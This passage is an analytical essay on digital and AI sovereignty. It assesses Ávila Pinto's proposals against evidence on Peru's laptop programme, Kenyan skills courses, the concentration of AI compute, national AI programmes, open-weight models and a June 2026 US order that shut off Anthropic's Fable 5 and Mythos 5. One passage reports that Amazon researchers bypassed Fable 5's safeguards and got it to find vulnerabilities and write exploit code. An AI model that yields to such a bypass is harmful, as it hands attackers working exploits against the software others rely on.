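That study, *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), used 531 rural primary schools that had been randomly divided into two groups. One group joined the programme in 2009, and by the end of the year almost all its pupils had a laptop. The comparison schools began to receive laptops in 2011 and had 0.4 per pupil by 2019. This narrowed the gap in laptop access between the groups, but the results held when the researchers looked only at earlier years and older pupils, for whom the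 gap was larger.

In a summary of the study, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, give these results:

| Outcome | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| Second-grade exam results, 2009–2016 | No clear gain; any improvement was below 0.05 standard deviations, which is very small |
| Pupils moving up to the next grade | 1 percentage point fewer |
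| Finishing primary or secondary school, or enrolling at university | No effect |
| Finishing primary school on time | 2.1 points fewer, but too imprecise to rule out no effect |
| Use of the XO at home | 20 points more |
| Digital skills | Better on the XO, slightly better on desktop computers, no better on the internet |
| Language, memory and reasoning tests | No effect |

Test scores can't show whether a country is sovereign. Its pupils could excel in mathematics while every ministry ran on software that only a foreign company could repair. Reading scores also don't measure whether anyone learned to program, which was the ambition Ávila Pinto admired in One Laptop per Child.

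The results on skills matter more for her argument. There was little sign of skills that carried over to other machines, which one would hope to see if laptops were going to produce a generation of makers. Teachers in the programme were 35 percentage points more likely to have received training, which was planned to last forty hours, but their own digital skills did not improve, and they used the computers in class only slightly more. Peru supplied the machines but did not manage to change what happened in lessons, a failure of state capacity that owning the hardware would not have fixed.

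### When sovereignty policy deepens dependence

Training doesn't always help, even when people learn something. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jani, 2026) reports research in Kenya by Jili, the scholar who wrote on Nairobi's cameras; the byline misprints the name. The Kenyan government promotes courses in cybersecurity, data science and AI as a route to national independence. In practice, the programmes bring global technology companies into public institutions, fit education to what employers abroad want, and prepare workers for lower-paid jobs in the industry, such as labelling data or moderating content. Chinese companies build much of the underlying infrastructure, and American companies control most of the platforms.

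Jani calls this the "skills fix", which makes a country's position in the world economy look like a shortage of qualifications. In *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, Effoduh (2026) finds a similar pattern in regulation, where Morocco and Nigeria borrow foreign models with little adaptation and remain dependent.

The Kenyan work shows that a sovereignty policy can deepen dependence, but not how often this happens or how Kenya would have fared without the courses, which may well have helped the people who took them. It also doesn't fully test Ávila's programme, because she wants public money and free software, whereas Kenya relied on partnerships with large companies. But a government that lacks the money for her programme will be tempted by such partnerships. Ávila saw the same thing in Latin America, where companies offered officials "free" courses that became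 training in brand loyalty.

### The 2022 plan for Latin America

In her later work for Fundación Carolina, Ávila distinguishes more clearly between states' capacities, sorting Latin American countries into three groups. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Uruguay, Mexico and Colombia could supply most of the technology they need if someone cut them off, though at a higher cost and less efficiently. A mixed middle group depends largely on imports. She sees total dependence in the third group, which includes Paraguay, much of the Caribbean and most of Central America, including her own country, Guatemala.

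If only six countries could manage largely alone, though not comfortably, then national sovereignty is the wrong goal for most of the others. Ávila therefore wants the region to negotiate together and to have a shared digital market, a Latin American cloud, and social networks run by universities and cooperatives. She imagines a good future and a bad one. In the bad one, governments with closed systems track everyone's movements and speech. She supports this fear with journalists' findings that states from Mexico to Brazil spied on judges, reporters and opponents. This account of state power is much franker than her 2018 one, although she still credits Cuba and Venezuela with "important advances" in technological sovereignty and again leaves out their treatment of critics.

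The good future depends on rich countries suspending trade disputes, Latin America making the largest investment in connectivity and knowledge in its history, and the region's governments renegotiating their treaties together. Ávila calls every part of this feasible for the region as a whole, but she doesn't estimate the cost.

She thought the moment was favourable because left-wing governments were returning to power and would overlap for several years. Argentina elected Javier Milei the following year. Amadeu told the Institute of Network Cultures that Argentines now find it very hard to take part in joint projects because the new government is destroying public infrastructure.

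## Sovereign AI and concentrated compute

Ávila Pinto wrote in 2018 that user data was the raw material of AI and that a few countries dominated AI innovation. Her only reference to compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is a phrase about the "computational power" of large technology companies. She doesn't discuss who makes the chips or what it costs to train a model.

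Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins report in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that the computing power used to build leading AI models has doubled about every six months. A country can now have plenty of data and still lack the means to build such a model.

Many governments have responded with programmes for sovereign AI, which aim to give a country control over the data, compute, models and rules behind the AI it relies on. Singh and Sengupta (2025) proposed this four-part division in *Sovereign AI*. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) adopts it and describes a range from full domestic control to managed reliance on foreign suppliers.

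### Where the compute is

In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues listed the cloud regions of six large companies, three American and three Chinese. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres whose computers customers can rent. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered Nvidia's AI chips. Of these 101, China had 27 and the United States 22. Nine regions had the newest chip, the H100, and eight of those were in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

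Training a model takes many powerful chips working together, while running a finished one can take fewer or older chips. The researchers call countries with chips suitable for training the "Compute North" and those with chips better suited to running models the "Compute South". Countries with no public cloud AI compute are the "Compute Desert", which covers most of the world. These groups only partly match the usual Global North and South. India had a cloud region with the A100, the generation before the H100, while Switzerland had only an older chip and Norway had none.

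The census counts places rather than chips, so a huge cluster and a tiny one count the same. It also leaves out Google's own chips and the clusters that companies keep for themselves. The experts the researchers interviewed thought American regions generally had more chips of any given type, so a better count would probably show a larger American lead.

A later census, which added three European cloud companies, found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The European Union had 27, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one. The 2023 list had also included Argentina, Chile and Peru, each with one region using a chip from 2017. Either the cloud companies had retired those chips or the researchers no longer counted them.

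Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate converts different chips into H100 equivalents based on their peak speed, and it leaves out some owners. It is still better evidence for Ávila's premise about who owns the infrastructure than anything she could cite in 2018.

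### A data centre on national soil

Data centres in one country can have owners from another. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) separate three questions: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, where the data centres' owners come from, and where the chip suppliers come from.

Suppose Brazil's health ministry uses an AI system to read X-rays. The system runs in an American cloud company's data centre near São Paulo, on chips that Nvidia designed in California and had made in Taiwan.

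| Level | Government with authority | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Brazil | Inspect the site, apply Brazilian data protection law, or close it |
| Cloud company | United States | Demand data from the company, or order it to stop serving the ministry |
| Chip supplier | United States | Block exports of new chips and replacements |

The company remains under American authority even if it keeps the data in Brazil. As Tech Policy Press explains, the US CLOUD Act applies to a provider wherever it stores the data, and so does China's National Intelligence Law. If the ministry moved to a Chinese cloud company in the same city, its provider would be under Chinese authority instead.

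The American measures would also take effect at different speeds. An order to the cloud company could stop the X-ray system the same day. A ban on chip exports would leave the installed chips running, and the ministry might have years to adjust. Using a Brazilian operator with American chips would therefore remove the more urgent danger, though the country would still depend on Nvidia.

Few countries have such an operator on a large scale. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. This figure is a first estimate from public information and uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity. ITPro quotes the researchers' conclusion that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have both the data centres and domestic companies running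 them, though the study leaves out small local providers.

### The cutoff of June 2026

A foreign government can also restrict access to the AI model itself, wherever it runs. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

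*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models remained available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the security reason for the order. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its account is right, the order did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

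The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that law, the Commerce Department can notify a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but a ban covering every foreigner was unprecedented. The legal basis could also be weak because a method for finding software bugs is not closely related to weapons of mass destruction.

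On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Access returned the next day.

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported that Europeans had already worried about an American "kill switch". In the Global South, the reaction is easiest to follow in India, where technology leaders pressed for an independent set of Indian systems, according to Bhushan's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.'s Call for Sovereign AI* (2026). Little policy followed at first. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026) found that a proposed fund had no legislation behind it and that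 a call to adopt open-source systems had no coordinated plan.

Ávila Pinto warned of a "lawful but illegitimate suspension" of services to a foreign government or its key industries. The cutoff resembles this because one government used its authority over one company to remove a service from people around the world, who had no say. She also wrote that suppliers were susceptible to "secret orders", though this order became known because Anthropic announced it.

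But the government was targeting a supposed security flaw, not a foreign country, and American customers lost access too. The models were only three days old, so few people could have depended on them yet, and customers could go back to the older Claude models. Her phrase also fits only if the suspension is lawful, which nobody outside the government could properly judge without the text. The episode is good evidence that Washington can cut off foreign users of an American model within hours, but much weaker evidence of what would happen to a country whose hospitals or tax office relied on one.

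It also exposes a gap in her remedy, since owning the data centre would not have helped. Customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds lost access too. A government needs both a model it can keep running and somewhere to run it.

### China's draft controls

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

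The American order stopped people from using a model remotely. China's draft would allow remote use of restricted models but control their installation on foreign machines. A government seeking sovereignty would want to install the models on its own machines. The proposal may still change, and China's commerce ministry has said that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

*Programmable Sovereignty* argues that only the United States and China can come close to controlling the whole chain of AI production. Ávila Pinto already described a race between the two in 2018, but nearly all her examples of dependence were American. A poorer country now has two jurisdictions to worry about. It may be able to play one supplier off against the other, or both may press it to choose.

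### National programmes and their cost

By 2026 some 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, according to a former acting US commerce secretary's article for the think tank Brookings (2026). India's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees ($1.14 billion). It pays for shared computing infrastructure and supports private companies that build models for India's many languages. Outlook Business reports that the government chose twelve companies to develop Indian foundation models, the large general models that others adapt to particular tasks. Brazil's 2024 AI plan includes about 23 billion reais of spending over four years, some of it on a supercomputer.

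Supporters of these programmes argue that a country learns to build AI by building it, and that foreign companies have little reason to serve small languages well. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) mentions SEA-LION, a Singaporean government model that beats the leading corporate models on Indonesian languages. National politics can also matter, as when Korean efforts to build local models gained support after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands, which South Korea controls, as disputed with Japan.

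The case against sovereign AI projects is that scarce money could do more good elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it. A health ministry could spend its budget on a mediocre national model or on nurses who use a good foreign one. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, more than 800 times the IndiaAI budget. That valuation doesn't measure what Anthropic spends on training, but a government with India's resources is unlikely to match the best American models by spending on the same things. Data centres also use land, water and electricity that nearby communities may need.

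Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity, try to put this choice into a formula. In their model, a government divides its budget between data, compute, models and norms, with diminishing returns on each. Control over models depends on data multiplied by compute, so a country that buys chips but has no usable data gets little from them. The government should divide its budget so that another rupee would bring the same gain in sovereignty in any of the four areas.

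It must also choose how open to be to foreign technology. Openness brings benefits that level off and a risk that rises steadily. The best level comes out as:

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

In the formula, α is the weight the government gives to sovereignty, g and k describe the benefits of openness, p is the harm from exposure to foreigners, and λ is how much the government minds that exposure. If the June cutoff leads a government to raise its estimate of p, it should become less open, according to the formula.

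However, the formula leaves out what the country has built at home, so it implies that a government with a good local substitute should be as wary of foreign suppliers as one with none. In practice, a substitute makes it safe to be open to them. Singh and Sengupta also don't measure the formula's quantities for any country, so their conclusion that India is weakest in models rests on their judgement of its policies.

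### Managed interdependence

They favour "managed interdependence" instead. A separate Brookings paper, published in February 2026, explains how it would work. A government lists what it depends on at each layer, from minerals and energy to chips, models and skilled people. It then picks the dependencies it can realistically reduce, finds additional suppliers and partners, and requires systems that work together and can move from one supplier to another. This resembles Ávila's proposal that states insist on open standards when they buy technology, but it leaves out her larger demand for state control of critical infrastructure.

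Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, stresses agency, interoperability and openness. He shares the preference for systems that work together, but agency requires more than a second supplier, because a country's people must be able to understand and change the technology. With Jiang, he has warned that governments may use the language of digital sovereignty to hide a desire for more control. Ávila's examples of Cuba, Venezuela and Russia raise the same problem.

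Interdependence protects a country only if its partners need something from it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* lists possible sources of leverage: critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market and valuable local data. It adds that a country may be able to use this leverage only once before companies find alternatives. Small countries have little leverage on their own, which is a good reason for Latin American countries to negotiate together, as Ávila proposes.

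### Sovereignty as a service

Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer products for AI sovereignty in response to government demand. Stanford HAI finds that these products can increase domestic control over computing, data and the use of models, but often shift dependence rather than remove it. Rafael Grohmann and Alexandre Costa Barbosa call such offerings "sovereignty-as-a-service". They argue that large technology companies are taking over the word "sovereignty", which critics had used against them.

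Yew and colleagues, who report the charge, compare these sales with the contracts that gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East during the twentieth century. Governments hoped the contracts would bring development, but the companies gained control over territory. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to buy a resource and AI companies say they are bringing one. They suggest measuring how much technology actually passes to the buyer.

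A ministry could test any "sovereign" product by asking whether its own staff could run the system if the seller left, whether the seller can switch it off remotely, and which country's courts can demand the data. A product that passes even one of these tests may be better than an ordinary cloud contract. Grohmann and Barbosa's charge is most convincing when a company markets a system as sovereign but keeps the ability to switch it off.

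### Open-weight models

Open-weight models partly avoid this problem. The developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. A later export order may stop updates, but it can't disable a copy that a ministry already has. Chinese companies have kept releasing open-weight models that rival Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 during the cutoff, so a government could already run a model comparable to that fallback under its own control.

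The ministry would still need chips, electricity and engineers, and it would depend on the developer for the next version. China's draft controls exempt technology that is already public, but no company has to publish its next model. A government that builds its services around free Chinese models could find in two years that the best ones are no longer free.

Open weights also give users less than free software does, because a model's parameters are billions of numbers that even its developers understand poorly. Local engineers can train the model further on their own language or laws, though they may not know what data it was originally trained on. Chinese models often follow the government's line on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, and further training may remove some of this without revealing what else the model has learned.

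These limits may be acceptable for much government work. A tax office sorting letters doesn't need the most capable model, and it gains a lot from one that no foreign company can withdraw. Open weights are less helpful to a country that wants to shape the technology itself.

### Ávila's position today

Ávila was already calling for publicly funded AI in 2018. In her 2022 paper on Latin America, she worried about what would happen to the region if conflict divided its loyalties between China and the United States. She wanted a "sovereign and collaborative" digital transformation and closer relations with Europe, which would give the region a partner besides the two dominant powers.

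The Open Knowledge Foundation, which she leads, published an open letter on open source AI in November 2025. In the stricter sense of the term, open source AI requires releasing a model's code and information about its training data as well as its weights, which would remove some of the uncertainty that open-weight models leave. The foundation has also worked with Uruguay and Brazil on shared AI tools for public data, and in November 2026 it called for treating open knowledge as critical infrastructure.

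These are an organisation's positions, so they don't show how much of the 2018 article Ávila still agrees with. They are closest to the proposal on the article's last page, where she asked for policies that follow the logic of the digital commons. Her demand that constitutions guarantee state control of critical infrastructure is a different kind of remedy from a commons. Uruguay and Brazil can share the cost of developing AI tools for public data, but each still needs compute to run them.
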